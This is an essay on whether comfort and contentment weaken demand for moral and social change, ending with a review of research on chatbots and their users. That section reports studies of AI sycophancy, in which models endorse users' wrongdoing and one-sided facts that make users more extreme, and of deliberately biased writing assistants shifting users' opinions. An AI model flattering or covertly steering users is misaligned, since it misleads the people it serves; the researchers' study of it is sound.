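Tocqueville made one exception to his general rule. He wrote that if America ever had a great revolution, inequality between black and white people would cause it. The Civil War began about twenty years later, so he predicted well, but the war also counts against the rule. Southern slaveholders seceded largely because they feared for their property, and Tocqueville had expected that fear to keep people away from violent upheavals.

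Tocqueville's second prediction comes from his study of the French Revolution, *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*. He found that France had grown richer in the two decades before 1789 at least as fast as in almost any later period. Officials had also begun to collect taxes more gently and to spend more on the poor. Yet people became angrier. The region around Paris, where reform had gone furthest, became a centre of the Revolution, while the strongest resistance to it came from Brittany and the area near the mouth of the Loire, where the old institutions had changed least. Tocqueville concluded that "the French found their position the more intolerable the better it became".

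Tocqueville argued that people put up with an evil patiently while it seems inevitable, and find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it. When a government removes some abuses, people also notice the remaining ones more. Frederick Douglass observed something similar in himself when he moved to a less brutal master.

The comparison between regions is weak evidence, because Paris differed from Brittany in many other ways. It was the centre of national politics, and its crowds were angry about the price of bread after the bad harvest of 1788. The end of serfdom in Russia is a better test. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen (2015) compared privately owned serfs, whom the tsar freed in 1861, with peasants who lived on state land and came under separate reforms. Unrest rose sharply among the former serfs after emancipation. However, the terms disappointed them, because they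 had to pay for land that many already considered their own. They may have rebelled because the reform gave them less than they expected, and a more generous one might have kept them quiet.

Tocqueville's account of France in the 1780s shows how prosperity can either reduce or increase the demand for change. Traders, manufacturers and people who had lent money to the state are usually the most loyal subjects, he wrote, but in France they became the most eager for reform. By 1789 the government owed its creditors nearly 600 million francs and paid them unreliably. Owning property made these people cautious as long as they thought change threatened it, but they turned against the government once its handling of money became the threat.

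Neither prediction covers people who have everything they want, since the small owners still want to be richer and the French of the 1780s wanted more each year. So wealth is a poor guide to satisfaction, and the two can move in opposite directions. Between 2005 and 2010, income per head in Egypt rose by about a third, while the share of Egyptians whom the pollster Gallup classed as "thriving" fell by more than half. The uprising against President Mubarak began in January 2011. Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina (2020) found, across more than a hundred countries, that nonviolent uprisings were more likely where life satisfaction had been falling.

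### Resentment as a cause of protest

Satisfaction often depends on comparison with others. During the Second World War, Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that American airmen were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen were, although airmen were promoted much faster. Stouffer attributed this to what he called relative deprivation, since an airman who had not been promoted knew many similar men who had. Karl Marx had earlier argued that a small house satisfies its owner until somebody builds a palace next door. An AI that gave everyone a bigger house could therefore still leave most people resentful if it gave a few of them palaces.

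Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (2012), combined 210 studies with 186,073 participants to see how well this kind of resentment predicts what people think and do. The average correlation between relative deprivation and all the outcomes, which included ill health and crime as well as protest, was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.23 in studies that used good measures, asked people how they felt about differences as well as whether they saw them, and matched personal grievances with personal behaviour and group grievances with collective behaviour. For example, someone who thinks that her colleague earns too much may look for another job, but she is more likely to join a protest if she thinks that employers underpay women in general.

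People's reported feelings about their own group's position compared with another group's had a correlation of 0.20 with collective action. This is a modest relationship, since differences in resentment would account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in how ready people were to act. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because most of the studies questioned people only once, and people may become resentful by joining a protest and listening to the other protesters.

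Smith and colleagues also warn against treating every kind of dissatisfaction as relative deprivation. Cantril's ladder measures the distance between what people have and what they hope for, but not whether they think they deserve better. A man may hope for a yacht without feeling wronged, and getting one would raise his score without removing any grievance.

A sense of injustice is only one reason people take part in collective action. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, combined 403 samples totaling 123,707 people and examined four motives: a sense of injustice, identification with a group, belief that acting together will work, and moral conviction. Each was moderately associated with collective action. The association with injustice was stronger when researchers asked people how angry they were than when they asked only whether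 a situation was unfair.

The correlation between a sense of injustice and collective action was 0.39 when researchers measured attitudes or intentions, but 0.25 when they measured behaviour, such as signing a petition. Moral conviction predicted behaviour (0.35) about as well as intentions (0.36), although only ten of the results for this motive concerned behaviour. If that holds up, it matters for the question of contentment, because people can be convinced that something is wrong without suffering from it. Agostini and van Zomeren found that the four motives also applied to members of advantaged groups who acted in solidarity with disadvantaged ones.

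These results suggest that comfort would reduce protest without ending it. A satisfied person has less to be angry about in her own life, but she may still have moral convictions, and with more free time and money she may be more confident that a campaign can succeed. This assumes that comfort does not change her convictions.

### Belief that the system is fair

People can feel better about an injustice by deciding that it is fair, without doing anything about it. Psychologists call this system justification. *System justification theory* (Jost, Wakslak and Tyler, 2008) describes a study that placed participants in an arbitrary hierarchy through a simulation called Star Power. Those who justified the hierarchy were more satisfied and felt less guilt and frustration.

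Wakslak and colleagues (2007), in *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification*, tested whether system-justifying beliefs make people less willing to help others. In their first study, participants who endorsed a system-justifying ideology felt less moral outrage and guilt, and were less supportive of helping disadvantaged people. In the second, half the participants read stories about people who had gone from poverty to wealth, and the other half read about innocent victims. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NYU Study Shows Diminished Sense of Moral Outrage Key to Maintaining View*, those who had read the success stories felt less outrage, were in a better mood and had weaker intentions to help. Their lower outrage, rather than their better mood, explained the weaker intentions.

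The experiment had no group that read something neutral, so it can't show whether the success stories calmed people or the stories about victims upset them. A single reading session also can't show how hearing success stories all her life affects someone.

In these studies, generosity depended on anger at something outside oneself rather than on a bad mood, and a cheerful person can presumably still feel that anger. The danger is that people in a comfortable society might explain their comfort by believing that everybody gets what they deserve. That belief would weaken their concern for others as well as their complaints about their own lives. It would also discourage conscience constituents and give Marcuse's contented consumers another reason not to look further.

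### Friendly relations between unequal groups

Friendship might have a similar effect. Psychologists have long recommended contact between groups to reduce prejudice, but Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, suspected that such contact also makes disadvantaged people less likely to demand equality. They divided students into two groups and let one hand out course credits to both. Before it did so, the groups talked either about what they had in common or about how they differed.

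Students in the weaker group who had talked about common ground expected a fairer share of the credits. They liked the other group more and paid less attention to its power. But the powerful group favoured itself whatever the conversation had been about, so their hopes were mistaken. Saguy and colleagues then surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to think that Jews treated Arabs fairly, and they supported social change less.

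An international team tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 12,997 people in 69 countries. Minority members who had more contact with the advantaged group supported change slightly less, with average correlations of −0.04 for ethnic minorities and −0.09 for sexual and gender minorities. But the more contact members of advantaged groups had with a minority, the more they supported change on its behalf, with correlations of 0.20 for ethnic majorities and 0.23 for heterosexual people whose gender matches their sex at birth.

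The negative correlations between friendly contact and demand for change are tiny, and friendly contact may not cause them. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. More contact correlated with slightly less perceived injustice (−0.07), less collective action (−0.06) and less support for policies to repair the disadvantage (−0.07). But people who have many friendly encounters with the other group tend to have fewer hostile ones, and hostile encounters make people more willing to demand change. When Reimer and Sengupta adjusted for hostile contact, friendly contact no longer predicted any of the three outcomes.

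Friendship therefore deserves little of the blame for reducing the demand for change, but a very pleasant society could still reduce it. If people protest because they are insulted, a society without insults may have fewer protests even where unequal treatment continues, as when an employer is polite to immigrants but pays them less.

What people talk about seems to matter too. *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members* (2016) reports experiments in which emphasising only an identity that disadvantaged people shared with the advantaged group made them less angry, less confident in their own group's power and less willing to act. Reminding them of their separate identity as well removed the effect. The University of Zurich's *Why addressing inequality can encourage social change* describes a later survey of more than 11,000 people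 by Tabea Hässler, Johannes Ullrich and 41 colleagues. People who had contact with other groups were more committed to equality if they discussed power and discrimination openly and the contact met each group's needs. So people can get on well and still want change, but it helps if they can talk openly about inequality.

### Television and uncensored news

In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found evidence that West German television made people in communist East Germany more content, the reverse of what governments have sometimes feared from foreign media. Most of the country could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller used this accident of geography to estimate the effect of watching it, with data from surveys of young East Germans in the last years before the Berlin Wall fell.

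East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in their country and more favourable to its government. Official records also showed that people who lived where they could not receive West German television were more likely to apply for permission to leave. Kern and Hainmueller think viewers used the programmes mainly as entertainment, which made a dull life under communism easier to bear.

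Dresden may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a richer society always causes resentment. Yet in the autumn of 1989 huge crowds marched in Leipzig, where people could watch West German television, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Kern (2011) later found no sign that access to West German television sped up or slowed the spread of the protests. A population can apparently be somewhat more satisfied one year and still join a revolution the next, once other people have shown that it is possible. Granovetter's thresholds would explain this better than average satisfaction does.

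In an experiment for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for eighteen months and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of the students given only access never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on the foreign news sites that the government blocks.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit these sites by offering rewards for answering quizzes about the news. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Some of what they learned reached their roommates, but not enough to inform the whole campus.

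Chen and Yang did not test whether satisfaction caused the students' lack of interest, though it resembles the contented indifference that people fear in an AI-run paradise. Students may have assumed that foreign news contained nothing important, or preferred not to attract attention. Whatever the reason, a few months of small rewards were enough to overcome their indifference. A contented public might be equally easy to interest in an injustice if somebody tried, but an agreeable chatbot would not try unless its designers or users wanted it to.

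### Security and wider sympathy

Several other scholars think that comfort makes people more likely to care about freedom and about strangers. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued, most fully in *The Silent Revolution* (1977), that people value most whatever was scarce when they were growing up. Those who grew up with hunger or war, whom he called materialists, give priority to order and a strong economy. Those who grew up safe and well fed, whom he called postmaterialists, take these things for granted and care more about free speech, self-expression and having a say.

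Inglehart's surveys asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. He called people who chose the first two materialists and people who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal in size among those born after the war. Later surveys found that each generation mostly kept its priorities as it aged, so youthful idealism alone could not explain the difference.

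Postmaterialists were on average better off than materialists, but Inglehart found them no more satisfied with their lives and often less satisfied with their society. They were also more willing to join protests. Once they had security, they wanted other things, including some for other people. This is some of the best evidence against the premise that satisfying present wants removes discontent.

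The four-goal question is a crude measure, however, because people are more likely to choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are rising, whatever their childhood was like. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and current economic conditions explained the answers better than early security did. If they are right, a society would need good schools as well as material comfort to produce the same values. Wanting more say in government is also only loosely related to moral progress, since people can use their say to exclude others.

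In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2005) argues that rising incomes make people more tolerant. People judge how well they are doing against both their neighbours and their own past. In a growing economy nearly everyone can be better off than they used to be, even though they can't all be better off than their neighbours. This makes people less anxious about rank, and so less hostile to immigrants, minorities and the poor. Friedman points to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which came during a long boom, and to the spread of segregation laws in the South during the hard times of the late nineteenth century.

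His main exception is the Great Depression of the 1930s, when Americans elected a government that brought in public pensions and unemployment insurance and gave workers new rights to organise. The 1960s were prosperous but also full of conflict, and Congress passed its civil rights laws after years of sit-ins, marches and arrests. Growth may have made white voters more willing to accept change, but people still had to demand it.

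Friedman warns that even a rich country becomes less tolerant if its living standards stop rising, so a world of complete satisfaction might not stay tolerant. An AI that raised everyone's income quickly might make people more generous for a generation. But their children would grow up used to abundance and would be no better off than they had been before. They could then compare themselves only with their neighbours, and Friedman expects people to become less tolerant when that happens.

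Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give a biological version of the argument from security. They compare morality to the defences of the water flea, which saves energy by growing a spiny helmet only if it detects predators while it is developing. In their view, people develop a tribal morality when they see signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, violence and competition for food. When those signs are weak, people can develop an inclusive morality, which gives weight to strangers and even animals.

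Buchanan and Powell hold that safety makes inclusive morality possible but does not guarantee it. They also stress that politicians can produce the same reaction as real danger with false signs of it, for instance by describing a minority as vermin or carriers of disease. Their theory explains why wealthy, peaceful countries have gone furthest in protecting minorities and animals, but so do several others, including Inglehart's and Friedman's, and it is hard to distinguish between the theories by comparing countries.

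British abolition only partly fits these accounts. Parliament passed the Act of 1807 in wartime and the Act of 1833 soon after a depression and riots, but the campaigners and their wealthier supporters were mostly safe from hunger. Security among the people who lead and pay for a movement may matter more than security in the country as a whole.

### Content for oneself, discontented for others

Comfort may make people less likely to protest about their own situation but freer to care about other people's, which would be one way to reconcile all this evidence. Mill admired comfortable people who care about the situation of others.

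The claim that comfort and satisfaction reduce the demand for change has reasonable support. Resentment modestly predicts protest, and satisfaction fell before several uprisings. The main complication is that people may start to expect more when their situation improves, as Tocqueville argued about France. Comfort should therefore reduce protest most when people do not expect it to keep growing and when their neighbours have about as much as they do.

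The most direct evidence on whether satisfaction reduces the demand for change comes from *Do Happy People Care About Society's Problems?* (Kushlev et al., 2020), which found that happier people tended to do more about social problems than unhappy people did. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about complacency, that happy people stop caring. But the evidence is correlational, and helping others may be part of what made these people happy. Much of what people do about social problems is also uncontroversial. Volunteering at a food bank, for example, helps people who need food without challenging the causes of their need.

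Some well-known psychology experiments suggested that richer people are less generous. Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) later used large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, and found that people of higher social class were generally more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. People who become rich through their work may differ in many ways from those who do not, so it is hard to know whether money made them generous.

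Lotteries avoid this problem because they distribute wealth by chance. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed several hundred American lottery winners and compared winners of larger and smaller prizes. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and perhaps slightly more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality hardly differed. This fits Tocqueville's first prediction rather well, since the winners mainly became keener to protect what they now had. It does not support the idea that comfort frees people to care about others, although opposing a tax does not imply indifference to the poor. Lottery winners also still live among people with less money, so a generous policy may take money from them, which it would not have to do if everyone became rich at once.

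The international survey of contact between groups found that contact was associated with less support for change among the disadvantaged and more among the advantaged, as the reconciliation predicts. But it measured contact, such as having a gay friend, and a higher income may not have the same effect. Agostini and van Zomeren's finding about solidarity is more helpful because it shows that people from advantaged groups act on the same motives as everyone else, though it does not show that comfort strengthens those motives. Smith and colleagues cannot settle the matter either, because they left out studies of people who resent another group's disadvantage, such as men dissatisfied that women earn less.

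Wakslak and colleagues' experiments are evidence against the reconciliation. Participants who believed that the system was fair felt less outrage about other people's disadvantages. If comfort encourages that belief, it weakens both kinds of discontent. Whether it does probably depends on where the comfort comes from. The British manufacturers who opposed slavery had little money invested in it, so they could find it disgusting with little risk to their own wealth. Sugar planters were just as comfortable, but their comfort depended on slavery, which gave them a strong motive to think it fair.

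In practice, discontent with one's own situation also overlaps with discontent about other people's. The black students who began the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 had more education and better prospects than most black Southerners, and many could expect a professional career. But the restaurants refused to serve them whatever their education, so they were protesting for themselves as well as for everyone else who was turned away. Their relative comfort did not remove this grievance, and it gave them time to protest.

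## Evidence from AI systems and their users

The students who began the sit-ins also had one another to talk to. More than a billion people now also talk to chatbots, often for advice or help with writing. If chatbots mostly told people they were right, or led them all to the same opinions, a society could lose much of its dissent even though many of its members were still unhappy.

### Feedback between users and models

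Companies train language models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People then read the models' answers, may come to believe them, and write things that go into the next round of training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lead to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and very hard to dislodge.

The argument depends on double counting. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that hens don't mind cages, and the company trains the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks the new version about hens and it agrees with her, she takes its answer as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own. She becomes more confident, a later version learns from that confidence, and the cycle repeats.

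In the mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines her measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the users. It gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

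*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1*,

the probability that the users' beliefs settle on the true value is zero. If the left-hand side is 1 or less, they are certain to settle on it.

With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101. Each user's confidence is multiplied by λ₁ on its way to the AI, which adds up the results from all 100 users, and the total is multiplied by λ₂ on its way back to each user. One round trip therefore multiplies confidence by 100λ₁λ₂. If both weights are 0.1, this product is exactly 1 and the loop doesn't amplify confidence, but any higher mutual trust is enough for lock-in. If both weights are 0.2, confidence quadruples with each round trip, and ten round trips multiply the group's initial confidence about a million times. By then each user has made only about twenty new measurements, far too few to correct an early mistake.

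The threshold falls as the number of users grows. With a million users, mutual trust of 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member of a large group less weight, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

The result depends mostly on the model's assumptions. Users never realise that the AI has learned from them, never talk to one another, and never stop trusting it, and the AI learns only from users. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from people as counteracting factors, and they leave open which effect would be stronger. The model also counts a belief as false if it differs from the true value by any amount, so a "false" belief can be nearly right. When 100 users make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out and the group may end up close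 to the truth. The result is more worrying for errors that most people share from the beginning, as moral errors often are.

This danger differs from contentment because the users in the model keep receiving new evidence, which in a moral case might include complaints from mistreated people, but they give it less and less weight. People in such a society could remain discontented without changing anyone's mind.

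Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by the same small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", run by the same model, which had access to all their opinions. On one topic, initially divided opinions were almost identical after 200 rounds. On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of the scale. But the instructions told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what high trust can lead to, without measuring how much trust people have. Copies of one model may also agree more easily than people do, as with the conventions that language models form among themselves.

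People defer to AI to some extent. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. People probably defer more easily about strangers' faces than about a moral question such as abortion.

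The lock-in paper's real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so sudden turns on those dates suggest that the new versions contributed to the change.

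The longer trends were less consistent. Over the year, the diversity of these moral and political concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest the rise may have occurred because users were discovering more of what a chatbot can do. They also analysed the most active 1 per cent of users, adjusting for other differences between conversations. In that analysis, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. Messages to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to belief, since someone who stops asking it about religion may still discuss religion with other people.

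### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots tend to flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what a user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51 per cent of a set of quarrels posted to a Reddit forum, in all of which the forum's readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

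Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a single reply. The effect on willingness to make amends was two to three times as large, and it made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. In all three experiments, people trusted the sycophantic replies more.

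Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This finding matters most for moral change, because a manager who asks a chatbot about his interns' complaint, and reads only that he has been generous to them, loses a chance to take the complaint seriously. But participants stated their intentions immediately after a single conversation, and Cheng and colleagues did not check who later apologised.

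Something similar happens with political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants rated their support for a policy such as gun control, and how certain they were, before the researchers assigned them a chatbot. Short conversations with a chatbot that validated their views made people more extreme and more certain, and one that challenged them had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The agreeable chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme, while its validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

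Greater certainty can sometimes help dissent. An agreeable chatbot might prevent the self-doubt that Tocqueville expected in a lone dissenter. It would have encouraged an eighteenth-century Quaker who thought slavery was a sin, but it would also have encouraged a planter and made him less willing to listen to the Quaker. So sycophancy seems to threaten persuasion more than it threatens discontent.

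In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how far to redistribute income. After saying which way they were leaning, participants decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The decisions made alone show how people do without a chatbot, which comparing the two chatbots could not show.

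The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but even then people ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the ordinary chatbot to move people further apart. The most likely explanation for the convergence is that even a sycophantic answer often contains a fact or an objection that the user had not thought of.

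This does not refute the earlier experiments. People have more reason to defend themselves in a quarrel with a friend than in a decision about a stranger's money. And a chatbot could leave someone surer that she is right than a blunter chatbot would, without making her surer than she would have been on her own. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found effects on political attitudes only from models instructed to agree or disagree, not from standard ones. Present chatbots therefore seem less harmful than the headline results suggest, but companies could change them. Researchers at Penn State also found that chatbots mirrored users' politics more when they could infer those politics from the conversation, and an assistant with years of someone's conversations could infer a lot.

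### A narrower range of opinions

If chatbots bring people's views closer together, reformers may have a different reason to worry, since their views usually start out far from everyone else's. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. This is better than moving them towards rumour and conspiracy theories, but in the 1920s, when many experts supported eugenics, such an AI would have led many of its users to support it too.

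There is strong evidence that models produce a narrower range of arguments than people do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of five leading models with those of the invited writers in 195 New York Times debates, each on a single question. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically said that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. One of the human writers discussed religious purification, and another argued that grace comes from accepting life's messiness.

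The models also took a strong position less often than the human writers did, in 63.4 per cent of essays on yes-or-no questions compared with 76.1 per cent. Kim and colleagues then asked the models for essays that differed from one another as much as possible. With this prompt, the five models together produced nearly every argument that several people had made, but only about two-thirds of those that just one person had made. New moral ideas usually begin as arguments that only one person makes, and so do many bad ideas.

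The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from ordinary life, because newspaper editors invite contributors who will disagree. Five people chosen at random might also say that hygiene is good in moderation. A narrow range of AI essays matters only if people adopt their arguments.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who had it write much of their text produced nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

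Abdulhai and colleagues' study of editing does not have this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three models. The students made small changes in many different directions. The models changed the meaning much more, and all moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. A campaigner who asks a model to fix the punctuation in a leaflet could end up with a milder message.

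Writing with AI can also change what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a social issue while an AI with a deliberate bias suggested how to finish their sentences. The views they expressed afterwards had moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers chose the direction of the bias, so an AI could presumably spread a reform this way as easily as hold one back, and people would then come to support the reform without anyone having to convince them.

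Whose opinions survive may matter more than how many do. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that most research on this subject measures the loss of variety without showing which perspectives remain. It cites other work in which models mostly reflected the views of a small, privileged group. Anderson would expect such a group to be the least able to see what is wrong with its own position.

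### Chatbots and the beginnings of movements

Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* argues that struggles against oppression start when people reflect critically on their own experience. It asks what will happen to such struggles if people leave their thinking to AI and talk to sycophantic chatbots instead of one another.

The consciousness-raising groups show why this might matter. A woman who told only a chatbot about her boss might have got sympathy and good advice about finding another job, but she would not have met other women with the same story. The company that ran the chatbot might have had thousands of similar conversations on its servers without any of the women knowing about the others. But once a movement has named a wrong, a chatbot can pass the name on. A typist who described her boss's behaviour to a chatbot today would probably learn within a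 minute that it was sexual harassment and that she could report it.

Researchers have tested only parts of the argument. They have shown that chatbots often take the user's side and that AI help can make writing blander. There is also slight evidence that agreement can interfere with reasoning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the result as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to seek confirmation of their beliefs.

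Nobody seems to have measured whether people who take a grievance to a chatbot talk to fewer people about it, are slower to notice that others share it, or are less likely to join a campaign. The experiments on personal conflicts mostly concern people who may have wronged somebody, but movements often begin with people who have been wronged. Researchers could test this better by having some workers with the same complaint discuss it with a chatbot and others discuss it with each other, then seeing which of them organise.

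### AI that supports deliberation

Designers can also build AI to help people disagree. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the top-ranked statements. The members vote on these, criticise the winning statement and receive a revised one.

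Participants preferred these statements to those of human mediators, though *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that only slightly more than 56 per cent did. Groups were also less divided after the process.

Tessler and colleagues report that, on average, the first statements gave the majority and the minority weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. They measured weight by how closely a statement's wording resembled what each member had written. A statement can resemble a dissenter's opinion because it mentions her concerns before siding with everyone else, so the measure is only a rough guide to whether she influenced the conclusion.

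An average also guarantees nothing to any particular minority. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the machine's voting method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if slightly more than half of the voters prefer it and voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable.

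Chooi and colleagues propose giving groups of participants a veto that grows with the size of the group. If 30 per cent of participants all prefer the same 70 per cent of possible statements to a given one, that statement cannot win. This would protect a sizeable minority from the statements it most dislikes, but it would do little for someone who is nearly alone. One dissenter among 100 people could block a statement only if she preferred at least 99 per cent of the alternatives to it. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences simulated with ChatGPT, so nobody knows yet how real groups would use such a veto.

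Larger groups may make it harder for minority views to survive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to let many thousands of people deliberate, but acknowledge that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views. An alternative is to leave the disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and the software maps the clusters of opinion without merging them. Such a map would at least show a small group of dissenters that they were not alone, which matters if people are hiding what they think.

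A more basic problem with measuring success by agreement is that the people most affected may have no say in it. In 1788 a panel of British planters and abolitionists might well have endorsed a statement in favour of less crowded slave ships. The panel would have become less divided, but no slaves would have been on it. King would have called this a negative peace, meaning an absence of tension without justice.

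Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, make a related criticism of chatbots designed to reduce polarisation. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. Their own prototype, CONSIDER, argues against the user's view on a divisive moral question to help her clarify her values, whether or not she changes them. They take the idea from Mill, who thought that without serious opposition people hold even their true beliefs as "dead dogma".

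Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe the design and its risks but not its effects on users. Other experiments are only partly encouraging. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain, but people thought them biased and preferred agreeable ones. A contented society could easily provide everyone with a disagreeable chatbot, but it could not make people want to use it. Nemeth's results are also discouraging, because a chatbot that argues whichever side the user rejects is a devil's advocate by design.

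### Learning from moral history

A chatbot trained only on present opinions will tend to repeat present moral mistakes. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt to address this by training on historical texts. It used texts from 1221 to 2022 to adapt existing language models, producing a smaller and a larger model for each of nine centuries. The models stand in for the people of their time, and 19 scores summarise the values each model expresses.

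*ProgressGym* sets three tasks for methods of training AI. The first is to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict later values from earlier ones. The third and hardest simulates how people and AI influence each other. The AI learns from a model of one century's people, and that model is then trained partly on the AI's answers. The score depends on whether that model's values end up closer to those of later centuries.

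This treats whatever people came to value later as progress. Over nine centuries that may often be right, but Prohibition and eugenics also counted as progress for a while. Nine centuries also provide only nine data points for learning a pattern. The models' original training included modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model is partly modern. And most of the people whose discontent mattered in those centuries, including nearly all slaves, left no books for the models to learn from. A model could learn from the surviving books that opinion turned against slavery without learning that slaves had kept running away.

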